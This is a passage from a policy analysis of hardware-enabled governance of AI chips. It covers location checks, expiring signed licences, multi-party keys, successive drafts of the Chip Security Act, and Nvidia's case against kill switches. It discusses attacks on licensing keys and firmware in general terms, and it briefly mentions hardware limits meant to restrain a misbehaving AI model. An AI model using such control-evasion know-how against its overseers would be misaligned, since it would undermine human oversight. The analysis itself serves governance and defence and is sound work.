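|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprints and re-runs | Which run a chip worked on and whether it followed the rules | Hashes; raw data only inside a trusted cluster | Proposal | Needs research |
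| Attestation from a protected mode | Which program ran on a genuine chip, and its result | The program's identity and result | Product for cloud security, not for policing large runs | Needs research |
| Recognising training | Whether chips were probably training a model | Power use or other readings | Tests on single chips and servers of up to eight; simulations of data centres | Deployable with honest users; near-term against cheats |
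| Network taps | Which chips exchanged data, and how much | Traffic volumes, and possibly contents | Proposal | Not rated separately |
| FlexHEG | How much computing a chip did and on what data | Signed totals and hashes | Proposal | Needs research |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are present and whether anyone tampered with them | Access to the site or the chips | Possible with existing methods | Deployable |

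Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and the 2026 tests fill part of that gap. They don't change his main conclusion that the methods most useful for an agreement between rival countries are also the least developed. Where chip owners cooperate, he suggests relying on the counters already in the chips, and he suggests developing enclosed guarantee processors for owners who don't.

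Ansari also argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find, as in nuclear inspections. This fits with Shavit's sampling, where a broken seal counts as a detection just as an incriminating fingerprint does. If a government tampered with 1 percent of its listed chips, 230 random inspections would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one tampered chip. The government would still have to let the inspector in, and the inspector would have to be able to see the damage.

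## What policy reports have proposed, and who would hold the keys

The same signed licence could stop smuggled chips from working, hold an American developer to a legal limit, or halt the largest training runs everywhere. Many proposals start with export controls, because those rules already exist and BIS has trouble enforcing them. Domestic limits and international treaties often come up as later uses. Whatever the purpose, a chip's owner has to trust whoever signs the licences, because the signer can switch off the chip by refusing to sign.

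### Exemptions for chips with a lock

When BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it also asked for technical solutions that would let it exempt chips it would otherwise restrict. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, welcomed the request in its *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security*. Two think tanks published longer studies of the idea in January 2024.

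The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) set out a plan for the US government in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It wants every export-controlled data-centre chip to contain a hardened security module, which would block the chip if its firmware was fake or out of date, or if it lacked a required licence. CNAS would start with firmware updates for chips going to countries with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show permanent traces of any tampering, and the generations after that would resist it. CNAS thought leading companies could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years, an estimate Ansari repeats.

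To start the work, CNAS asked for an executive order creating a working group under NIST, the federal standards institute. The Commerce Department would reward companies for their research with market access, which would save public money. For instance, it could promise not to extend export controls to more countries, or promise to stop presuming that it would refuse licences for lower-risk customers in China. BIS has since dropped that presumption for chips up to the level of the H200, so it has less to offer. CNAS also wanted a public prize for finding security flaws in current chips before anyone relied on their security features in China.

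CNAS ruled out secret monitoring and backdoors, and it would mostly leave consumer chips alone. It also pointed out that the government wouldn't have to use the mechanisms as soon as they are in the chips. That flexibility helps a government that doesn't yet know what risks it will face, but customers would be buying chips without knowing what rules a later government might enforce through them.

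RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* came out ten days after the CNAS report. Its subtitle refers to exempting items in the two export categories that cover advanced AI chips and the computers containing them. It discusses two controls, offline licensing and the Fixed Set. According to RAND's abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper introduces these mechanisms, relates them to export policy, and analyses possible attacks and defences. Chipmakers would restrict their chips in return for a larger market. For example, a maker might sell chips that work only in small pods to a country that couldn't buy the unrestricted version.

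BIS may not accept that bargain. O'Gara and colleagues think regulators might need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before relaxing existing controls. They consider it more feasible to avoid extending the controls to more countries. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) similarly proposed exempting chips with certain security features from new export restrictions.

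*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a tougher version. BIS would first lower the number of chips that buyers in less trusted countries could obtain under a licence exception, then allow up to the original limit of 1,700 if the extra chips had a "High Security" certificate. Exporters would have to report regularly on whether those chips still met the conditions. A chipmaker that did nothing would lose some of its present market, which it would keep under an exemption. The original limit came from the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration has rescinded (CNAS, *Noteworthy*, 2025), but BIS could apply the same method to a different limit.

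### Location checks with and without a lock

IAPS recommends a much smaller step. It wants chip designers to experiment with timed location checks on the chips most likely to be diverted, and thinks it is probably worth adding a check that a chip is outside restricted countries as soon as possible. It estimates the cost at under $1 million, well below what its later figures imply.

The method needs the owner's cooperation, but IAPS also describes what a regulator might do when a location report is missing or suspicious. The regulator could "region lock" the chip, as printer makers do with ink cartridges, so that it works only if its location is verified. Or the regulator could slow the chip's links to other chips until the owner explained the problem. IAPS leaves the design of such a lock to others. A lock would change the nature of the scheme, because an owner who chose not to report a location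 would lose the use of the chip.

In their 2026 report, Avellar and Grunewald chose checks that the government could introduce in about a year, and they expect people to investigate any suspected violation before punishing it. BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor could carry out the checks. No system for accrediting auditors exists yet, but they doubt that BIS could do all the work itself. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which they say would still not fully make up its shortage of resources.

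Location verification is also the idea that has come closest to official US policy. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, calls on the Commerce Department and two White House bodies to work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features". The aim is to make sure that advanced chips are not in countries of concern, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) reports. The passage doesn't mention licences or off-switches. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) notes that the method and its cost were still undecided. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. By using the word "explore", the plan supports further work on location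 checks but not a particular requirement. Congress would have to pass something like the Chip Security Act to require them by law.

### Limits on training at home

A government could use the same hardware to regulate its own AI developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) makes the general case that control over computing power can help governments see who is developing advanced AI, direct resources towards useful work, and enforce rules. Some of the methods it discusses would need fundamental research first.

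Sastry and Heim also warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power, which are some of the main objections to controls of this kind. They propose exempting small-scale computing and anything unrelated to AI. They also want regulators to use methods that protect privacy, review the controls regularly, and give people procedural safeguards against misuse. These limits would protect a student with one graphics card fairly well, but would do less for a company with 100,000 chips, which would depend on the regulator's decisions every time its licences expired.

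The power a regulator gains depends on the conditions it attaches to a licence. A limit on FLOP leaves it little discretion, since a run is either above the limit or below it. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, described a more demanding condition to Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*. A developer could deploy a model only if it had scored above a certain threshold in a particular evaluation, such as a safety test. Whoever wrote the evaluation could then decide which models reached the public, and could alter that decision by revising the evaluation.

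O'Gara and colleagues would reserve licensing for less trusted actors, or for a future in which AI is dangerous enough to justify it. They want researchers to build tools now that governments can later choose whether to use, because new hardware takes years to reach the market. They think governments are better placed than companies to insist on safety, since competition pushes companies to release products quickly. They also warn that governments could use carelessly designed tools for surveillance.

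The case for building these mechanisms into chips early is strong if the danger could arrive before new chips could be made. But safeguards against misuse of the mechanisms would have to be ready just as early, and a law is much easier to repeal than a circuit is to remove. The United States also has few rules for such a mechanism to enforce, since the 2023 reporting requirement is no longer in force.

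### A pause by treaty

The most ambitious proposals would use chips to stop the development of more powerful AI worldwide. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP. They would combine licences and limits inside the chips with a global registry, checks on buyers, export controls and quotas on chip production.

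Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster as examples of possible thresholds. The second figure is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A panel of experts would revise the thresholds, because any fixed number would become too high as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing. Tests of AI models would help set the limit but would not trigger the pause, because people can only test for dangers they have thought of.

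The paper cites an estimate that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, but chips with new circuits would probably not be widespread before mid-2032. A pause in this decade would therefore have to rely on firmware, inspectors and control of the chip supply. The paper sets out what a pause would need, without assuming that the political will, institutions or mature technology already exist.

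Most of its mechanisms come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. Agreement between the two papers is therefore not independent evidence that the mechanisms would work. In November 2025 MIRI also published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and some AI research, track AI chips and verify their use.

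A treaty could require less than a pause. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that developers may widely deploy a powerful model only after someone has evaluated its risks to international security and judged them manageable. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed FlexHEG, the guard processor with changeable rules, as a basis for international governance before anyone had settled what those rules should be.

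Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks developed for export controls could later help to monitor such agreements. Export controls would give engineers practice against determined cheats. But the United States designs these controls for use against China, while a treaty would need China to trust the same equipment, and chips that only Washington can unlock would be a poor starting point for negotiations.

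### When one party signs

CNAS suggests that either the chip's manufacturer or a regulator could issue the licence. The two arrangements may differ legally, but the chip works the same way under both.

Suppose the United States quarrels with an ally over trade and wants to stop the AI chips in that country's data centres. A US regulator with the only private key could do this by not renewing the chips' licences. If licences lasted 30 days, all the chips would stop within 30 days of the decision, and half would stop within 15 if renewal dates were spread evenly. Courts or Congress might object, but the ally would have no technical means of keeping its chips running.

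If Nvidia held the key, the government would have to order the company to stop signing licences. Nvidia would have strong commercial reasons to resist, and a court case could last longer than the licences. This gives the ally only limited protection, since an American company has to follow American law. Holding the key would also give Nvidia a new power over its customers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip designers could use hardware mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, such as Nvidia's restrictions on using gaming chips for large-scale AI training. A company that can refuse a licence on the government's behalf might also refuse one in a contract dispute.

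Foreign governments already worry about this sort of dependence. In CNAS's comments on the Action Plan, Vivek Chilukuri writes that foreign capitals are anxious about relying on American cloud companies and fear that Washington will use its leverage over technology as it has over trade. Some American proposals would use such leverage openly. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* recommends that importing countries, including allies, uphold US export controls or face strict limits on imports. Refusing a licence would go further than an import limit, because it would stop the chips a country has already bought as well as those it has yet to buy.

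A sole signer can also let its own customers' licences lapse by accident. The US government shutdown of 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than a thirty-day licence, so Congress would have to keep the licensing office open during a shutdown. If Nvidia signed the licences and refused to renew them, a government could order it to continue, but a government that refused would be harder to overrule. A single national key would therefore be unsuitable for a treaty between rivals, because its holder could renew its own licences and withhold everyone else's.

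### When several parties must sign

Petrie also mentions that a chip could require cryptographic approval from several parties. His 2024 firmware design has one regulator, but the change would be fairly simple. The chip could store five public keys and accept a licence only if at least three of the five parties had signed it. Or the parties could each hold a share of one private key, and any three could use their shares to produce an ordinary signature, so the chip would need no extra circuitry. In either case, a thief would have to steal from three parties to forge a licence.

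The choice of number has a less obvious effect. If n parties take part and a licence needs k of their signatures, the chips stop when

n − k + 1

parties refuse. With five parties and three signatures, that is three refusals. With five signatures, it is one. The table also shows how often a renewal would fail by accident if each party independently missed the deadline 1 percent of the time.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance that a renewal fails by accident |
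|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 20 |

Requiring all five parties to sign gives the best protection against an unauthorised training run but the worst protection for the ally, because the United States could stop the ally's chips by withholding its signature, just as it could if it held the only key. Each of the other four parties could do the same. If three signatures were enough, the United States would have to persuade two other parties to refuse as well. Daily licences that needed all five signatures would also fail by accident about 18 times a year.

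With a stop command, chips would run until enough parties signed an order to stop them. Requiring five signatures would make abuse very difficult, but one friendly party could then protect a developer that was breaking the rules by refusing to sign, and the developer could block the order anyway. An expiring licence avoids the blocking problem, but anyone who can veto its renewal can switch off the chips.

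If a treaty between the United States and China required both governments to sign every licence, either could stop all the chips it covered by refusing to sign. Supporters of a pause might welcome this, since AI development could continue only while both sides agreed to it. But China could refuse to renew licences in a dispute over Taiwan, and the United States could do the same in a dispute over tariffs. If one signature were enough, each government could license whatever it liked, and the treaty would restrain neither.

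A third signer would break the deadlock. If an international body held the third key and two signatures were required, one government could stop the chips over the other's objection only if the international body also refused to sign. That body would have the deciding vote whenever the two governments disagreed, so they would argue mostly about who appointed its staff. Choosing the members of a larger group would be just as contentious. O'Gara and colleagues want rules "agreed by democratic nations", which might reassure Japan or Germany but would give China no protection.

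The signatories could reduce the damage from a refusal by limiting what the licence covers. If chips needed a licence only for large training runs, a refusal would delay new models but leave existing ones running in hospitals and offices. However, the chips would have to distinguish training from other work reliably, and owners would have a strong incentive to disguise training as other work.

The parties would also need joint control of the firmware. In CNAS's design, the security module would force users to install patched versions, so whoever signed the firmware could send out an update that accepted licences only from the United States. Petrie's later design avoids this by fixing the public key in the chip's wiring, where no update can change it. However, the signatories could not then replace a stolen key, or add a key for a new treaty member, in chips already sold.

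## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some way to verify that American AI chips sold abroad have not gone to China or another restricted country. The US Commerce Department would choose the method. The Act would not require any chip to have a licence, so nobody would need to hold a key that could stop one. The sponsors have rewritten the bill several times since 2025, and many descriptions of it fit an earlier version.

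Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster introduced its counterpart, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. On 28 June, Huizenga proposed adding another revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.

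The June text details how the Act would work, but the final wording may differ. The Senate's version of the NDAA also includes the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the final NDAA with minimal changes, but Congress had not yet released the text.

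### Which chips it covers

The June text applies to the advanced AI chips that US export rules already restrict, to computers containing them, and to close equivalents. It exempts products not designed or marketed for data centres, which would include gaming cards. It also exempts ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and all chips inside the United States. The requirements could apply to a designer such as Nvidia, but not to a company such as TSMC that only manufactures the chips.

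The rule applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It therefore doesn't seem to cover chips already abroad unless their owners move them or pass them on. The Act would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China.

### Four kinds of check

The bills of May 2025 required every covered chip to have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". They defined such a mechanism very broadly, as anything in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical security measure. The June text keeps the broad definition but no longer insists on location verification. The mechanism only has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and the text lists four ways to do so:

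- Someone regularly audits or counts the chips at the approved site.
- An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable regularly attests that it can account for all the chips.
- A trusted landmark server exchanges timed messages with the chip, using software or firmware.
- Commerce accepts some other mechanism, or a combination, that can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a restricted country.

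In the second option, "attestation" means a company's statement, not a cryptographic signature from a chip. An American company making this statement must certify that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal.

So a chip might never have to report its own location. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could comply through paperwork, and an auditor could count the chips at a site with no internet connection. CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, points to these options when critics say that offline data centres could not comply. The options also make the bill weaker than some of its supporters suggest. According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren said any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text would let Commerce require such tagging, but would also let it accept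 an annual count instead.

The Secretary of Commerce would choose the techniques after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and could set different rules for different regions and companies. The techniques would have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, which excludes anything that needs years of chip design, such as Petrie's security blocks.

The June text also ties the requirement to recommendations that the Secretary must first send to Congress, so a Secretary who recommended only audits could probably require only audits. The committee's earlier version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", according to passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

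The Secretary could also waive any part of the Act, but only after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips the Act doesn't cover. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

### Whether it requires an off-switch

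The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch. Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" "require any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, like the region lock that IAPS describes.

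This clause was not in S. 1705 when Cotton introduced it. That version didn't require an off-switch either, but it would have had Commerce study "methods to modify the functionality" of "illicitly acquired" chips. Such methods could include slowing the chips or switching them off. If the Secretary found any of the mechanisms in the study appropriate, Commerce would have had to require them within two years.

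Press reports in 2025 that the bill left room for a kill switch were therefore right about the version introduced in May, though it did not require one. When Nellis covered the House bill for Reuters that month, he described a requirement to verify location and did not mention an off-switch. A House draft of the *Chip Security Act* from July 2025 removed the study of ways to modify chips and added the kill-switch clause. Huizenga kept both changes in an August discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025).

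The clause means that the Act doesn't tell Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring one. CAIS Action Fund quotes the clause and overstates its effect by concluding that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The Act would let the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms later, and a future administration might argue that it could choose to include a kill switch among them. That reading would be strained, since the clause specifically names kill switches as something the Act does not call for, but a plain prohibition would have ruled it out. The Act also leaves the department's other export powers as they are, so whether BIS could make an off-switch a condition of an export licence would depend on those powers.

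Under the same list, Commerce would not have to require location checks that need "physical changes to hardware", such as a tamper-proof enclosure to protect the chip's key. It would also not have to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The 2025 drafts lacked the word "meaningfully", so the newer text seems to allow a mechanism that weakens security slightly.

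### Deadlines, reports and records

The deadlines have roughly doubled since the first version. The last column assumes that the Act becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Bills of May 2025 | Text of June 2026 | Latest date under the June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | No such step | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | No such step | 270 days | September 2027 |
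| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce studies stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years, then yearly for three years | December 2028 for the first study |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Within 2 years of the study, if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the study | December 2030 after the first study |

The later studies would also be narrower. S. 1705 required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip has computed. The July 2025 draft removed that requirement. The Secretary could still add other methods of preventing unauthorised use, but would not have to consider whether chips could report on training runs.

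The Senate bill of May 2025 would have required a company with an export licence to tell BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or showed signs of tampering. The committee's version of March 2026 lowered the threshold, requiring a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The exporter would then have to report a chip that had stopped replying, even without evidence of smuggling.

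The committee's version called for a final rule that "includes" this duty, but under the June text the rule only "may include" it, so Commerce could leave it out. If Commerce kept the duty, it would still have to decide who must report: the chip's designer, the server manufacturer, the exporter or the data centre.

CAIS Action Fund says the location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That description fits the 2025 wording better than it fits the later versions. The June text also lets Commerce verify a chip's location and ownership by any method it considers appropriate. Commerce could keep a record of where every exported chip is and who is using it, and could require designers, sellers and shippers to supply the information.

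In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need only the equivalent of ten more full-time employees under the committee's version of the bill. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031.

### A server that leaves Malaysia

Suppose that in March 2028 an American manufacturer legally sells a server with eight Nvidia chips to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. On 1 June the owner unplugs it and sends it to Shenzhen, in southern China. In November 2025 US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals over chips allegedly smuggled to China by a similar route, through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

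When anyone would notice depends on the mechanism Commerce has chosen. The Act doesn't set how often checks happen or how long a company has to investigate a failure. The table assumes that timed messages are sent weekly, that audits and statements are yearly and were last due in May, and that companies have 30 days to investigate.

| Mechanism | What reveals the loss | When BIS might hear |
|---|---|---|
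| Timed messages | The server has not replied by 8 June | About 8 July 2028 |
| On-site audit | An auditor cannot find the server in May 2029 | May or June 2029 |
| Company statement | The company admits in May 2029 that the server is missing | May or June 2029, or never if the company lies |

With timed messages, the landmark's operator, which might be Nvidia, the manufacturer or a contractor, would notice first. If the new owner in Shenzhen blocked the messages, the landmark would receive no reply, and BIS would learn that the server was missing but not where it was. If the server replied, the round trip to Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds instead of perhaps one or two, too long to confirm that the server was still in Malaysia.

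An auditor might find the empty space in the rack, or a replica with the right serial number, as in the Super Micro case. A written statement would be worth little if the signer had sold the server. Commerce might also refuse statements from an unfamiliar Malaysian company, since the option is meant for American companies and others that Commerce considers reliable.

In every case, BIS would hear about the loss only if the final rule included the reporting duty or BIS asked. The June text doesn't require anyone to tell the Malaysian authorities.

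The server would keep running at full speed in Shenzhen, and nobody could use the mechanism to switch it off, slow it down or get it back. BIS could investigate the buyer and the exporter, seek penalties under existing export law, and refuse licences for further sales to the same buyer. These measures would work better against an established data centre than against a shell company that had disappeared.

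A report five weeks after the server left would also be too late to stop a burst of shipments like the one alleged in the Super Micro case, since the last servers could leave before BIS heard about the first. But that buyer allegedly kept ordering for two years, so an early warning could have stopped some of the later orders. Stopping repeat orders like these is probably the most useful thing the Act could do for export controls.

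### Predictable audits and long deadlines

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, argues that the committee's version is too weak because "periodic" audits need not be random. A data centre that knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits.

The wording allows surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in the rule. It could also use the fourth option to adopt the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald suggest. But an announced annual visit would also satisfy the text, and would give a smuggler almost twelve months between inspections.

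Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Commerce might not require even basic mechanisms until December 2027, and stronger ones might take about four years. She notes that these are upper limits and wants the public to press Commerce to move faster.

There is a reasonable case for taking more than the original 180 days, because Commerce could use the time to find out how often timed location checks would wrongly flag honest data centres. The June text also leaves only 95 days between the proposed rule and the final one, which is little time to deal with objections from the whole industry. However, the extra months would not bring better technology into the first rule, which can use only techniques that were feasible when the Act became law. Audits need no new technology, so Commerce could require them for high-risk buyers much sooner.

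Finally, she argues that the record of chips and their users should be compulsory. This change would probably improve the Act more than an earlier deadline would, since timed checks and audits both depend on that record.

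## The argument that an off-switch is a security hole

Nvidia's best-known argument is against an off-switch, which several of the policy reports propose but the Chip Security Act doesn't require. The fullest version is in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, he was answering both China's internet regulator, which had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors, and American lawmakers who wanted controls in chips.

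Reber doesn't set out his argument in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. If an outsider can trigger a control, the control is a vulnerability.
2. A flaw in hardware is permanent, because nobody can patch a circuit.
3. Attackers will find the flaw or steal the keys that operate the control.
4. The same chips run in hospitals and air-traffic systems, so an attack could do great harm.
5. The Clipper Chip, a US government scheme of the 1990s, shows how such projects end.

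He concludes that Nvidia's chips should never have kill switches. He warns of a "gift to hackers" and single points of failure but doesn't mention stolen keys. Key theft belongs in the argument because it is the simplest way to abuse a control that has no flaws.

Reber does not object to tools that owners run themselves, such as features for finding or wiping a phone remotely, because they are optional software under the user's control. He says the same of Nvidia's monitoring and diagnostic programs. He compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

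This distinction combines several differences that don't always go together. Nvidia has required some foreign cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence since November 2026, but the tool still can't stop a chip. An off-switch in software can be just as dangerous as one in hardware. Security depends most on whether anyone except the owner can stop the chip.

### Whose security

Engineers normally design a chip's security to protect its owner from other people. O'Gara and colleagues, several of whom are university researchers in hardware security, point out that hardware-enabled mechanisms reverse this, because the owner may be the attacker. A regulator would consider it a success if a smuggled chip stopped working, but a chip that somebody else can stop is less dependable for its owner.

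So the first premise is true from the owner's side, and only the size of the risk is in question. The owner is at risk even if nobody steals the key, since its rightful holder could misuse it. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and calls it political, not technical, because many countries would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them.

Other hardware researchers see outside control as a safeguard. Ma and Forzani argue that AI systems need limits in hardware that no software can bypass, and compare these limits to the protected modes that Intel and ARM already build into processors. The limits are meant to restrain a misbehaving AI model, so the owner might welcome them.

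Reber writes that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. A supporter of licensing could agree and reply that Petrie has published his designs. Publication lets researchers look for flaws and lets owners prepare for a failure, but it doesn't stop someone who has the key.

Electricity meters show why an off-switch can be a security hole. By 2010 governments were replacing ordinary meters with "smart" ones that a supplier could switch off remotely, mainly to move customers who didn't pay their bills onto prepaid tariffs. *Who controls the off switch?*, by Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Shailendra Fuloria, described how an attacker who took over the control centre could order every meter to cut the supply, then to replace its cryptographic keys with new ones that the supplier didn't have. The supplier could not turn the power back on, and people would have to bypass their meters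 by hand. Schneier (2010) passed the warning on in *Security Vulnerabilities of Smart Electricity Meters*, a post on his security blog.

This switch was public knowledge, as Italy's main utility had already installed more than 30 million smart meters and used them openly. Anderson and Fuloria described a hypothetical attack, but their reasoning applies to any published stop command. They wanted the designers to publish their plans for open review and add other protections.

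An emergency "on" button for every electricity customer could protect against an attack on the off-switch, but the idea was rejected because criminals could use the button to steal electricity. AI chips have the same problem, since an override that kept a hospital's servers running during an attack would also keep a smuggled server running. A small reserve would be a better compromise. Some prepaid meters release an extra 20 kilowatt-hours when the customer presses a button. A chip could hold one emergency day of use, which would help a smuggler very little. It would have to record in permanent memory that it had used the reserve, or the owner could get another day by restarting it.

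### Why a lapsed licence fails differently

The meter attack works because the meters obey a command to stop. A chip that needs regular licences has almost the opposite weaknesses:

| What goes wrong | Chip that obeys a stop command | Chip that needs a renewed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the key | The thief can stop every chip he can reach | The thief can keep chips running without approval |
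| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop the chips | All the chips stop when their licences run out |
| Someone cuts the connection | The chips keep running | The chips stop when their licences run out |

Stealing a licensing key therefore mainly hurts the regulator. A thief can sell licences to smugglers, but he can't use them to shut down a hospital's data centre. To do that, he must stop genuine licences from arriving, which would give owners some warning. If chips hold seven-day licences and renew them every day, he has to keep the licensing office offline for six days before the first chip stops, whereas he might need only a few minutes if the chips accepted a stop command.

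Petrie's firmware design may be an exception. Under this design, a chip rejects any licence whose number isn't higher than that of the last one it used. A thief with the regulator's key could sign a licence with the highest possible number and a tiny allowance, and any chip that accepted it would then reject every genuine licence. The thief would still have to get the licence into the owner's machines. A designer could prevent the attack by having chips refuse large jumps in the number, or by using nonces.

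### The key that chips already trust

Nvidia's customers already depend on a key they don't control, because an H100 won't start unless its firmware has a valid signature. O'Gara and colleagues compare licensing to this check, called secure boot, which they describe as an extreme kind of throttling because a chip that fails it doesn't start at all.

Someone who stole the firmware key could sign a version that did nothing. Rollback protection keeps old, flawed firmware off the chip. If installing the attacker's version also raised the chip's minimum version number, this protection would stop the owner from going back to firmware that worked, and the chip would stay broken. Anderson and Fuloria noticed a similar danger in smart meters, whose makers need a signing key for software updates. They warned that even an accidental fault in an update could disable eight million meters, with catastrophic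 results.

This is a good reply to the claim that outside control would be new, but it doesn't show that licensing adds no risk. A thief with the firmware key has to get the false update installed, and a careful data centre tries an update on a few machines first. If Nvidia closed, the chips already in use would keep working, while licensed chips would need new signatures for as long as anyone used them. Licensing also adds a second key without removing the first, and whoever holds the firmware key can remove a licence check in firmware.

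### Stolen keys and lost keys

Petrie suggests protecting the licensing keys with joint signatures, separate keys for different batches of chips, backups in several places, and hardened devices that sign licences without revealing the key. Each measure helps with some failures more than others.

Joint signatures reduce the risks of both key theft and key loss if the number required is well chosen. If a licence needs any three of five signatures, the chips stop permanently only if at least three keys are lost. If each key has a 1 percent chance of being lost during the life of the chips, the chance of losing three is about 1 in 100,000. A thief would also need three keys, so the same calculation applies to theft. Both estimates assume that the keys are lost or stolen independently. If all five offices use the same model of signing device, one flaw in it could expose every key, and so could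 a dishonest employee at its manufacturer.

Separate keys for each batch limit the damage. Divide a million chips into 20 batches of 50,000, each with its own key, and suppose again that a key has a 1 percent chance of being lost. The chance that at least one batch loses its key rises to

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%,

but such a loss stops only 5 percent of the chips. The average loss is the same as with a single key, and the worst case is much less likely. A theft would still matter, because 50,000 unlocked chips are enough for a large training run and smugglers would look for chips from that batch.

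Anderson and Fuloria also suggest limiting how fast a key can be used. In their example, the regulator has to approve each transfer of a meter to a new supplier, using equipment that normally allows only a few thousand transfers a day. At 5,000 a day, an attacker would need 800 days to take over four million meters. A supplier trying to rescue its customers would need just as long unless someone lifted the limit. Such a limit is hard to apply to chip licensing, because the office has to sign licences for every chip every few days.

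Protecting keys against theft can make loss more likely. If each of Petrie's kinds of security block depends on its own key, losing any one key could make the chip useless, because the chip needs licences for nearly all its blocks. Keeping more backups reduces that risk, but each backup is another copy to guard against theft.

### Which failures can be repaired

Reber calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This is largely true of Petrie's 2025 design, which builds the regulator's public key into the chip's wiring, but not of Petrie's 2024 design, which keeps the public key in firmware. If someone stole the regulator's private key, Nvidia could release an update with a new public key and block the older firmware.

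Honest owners would install that update, but anyone using forged licences would have a reason not to. A lost key is easier to deal with because all honest owners would want the update. In Petrie's design, the chip checks for a licence after it starts, so a chip without one should still be able to load new firmware.

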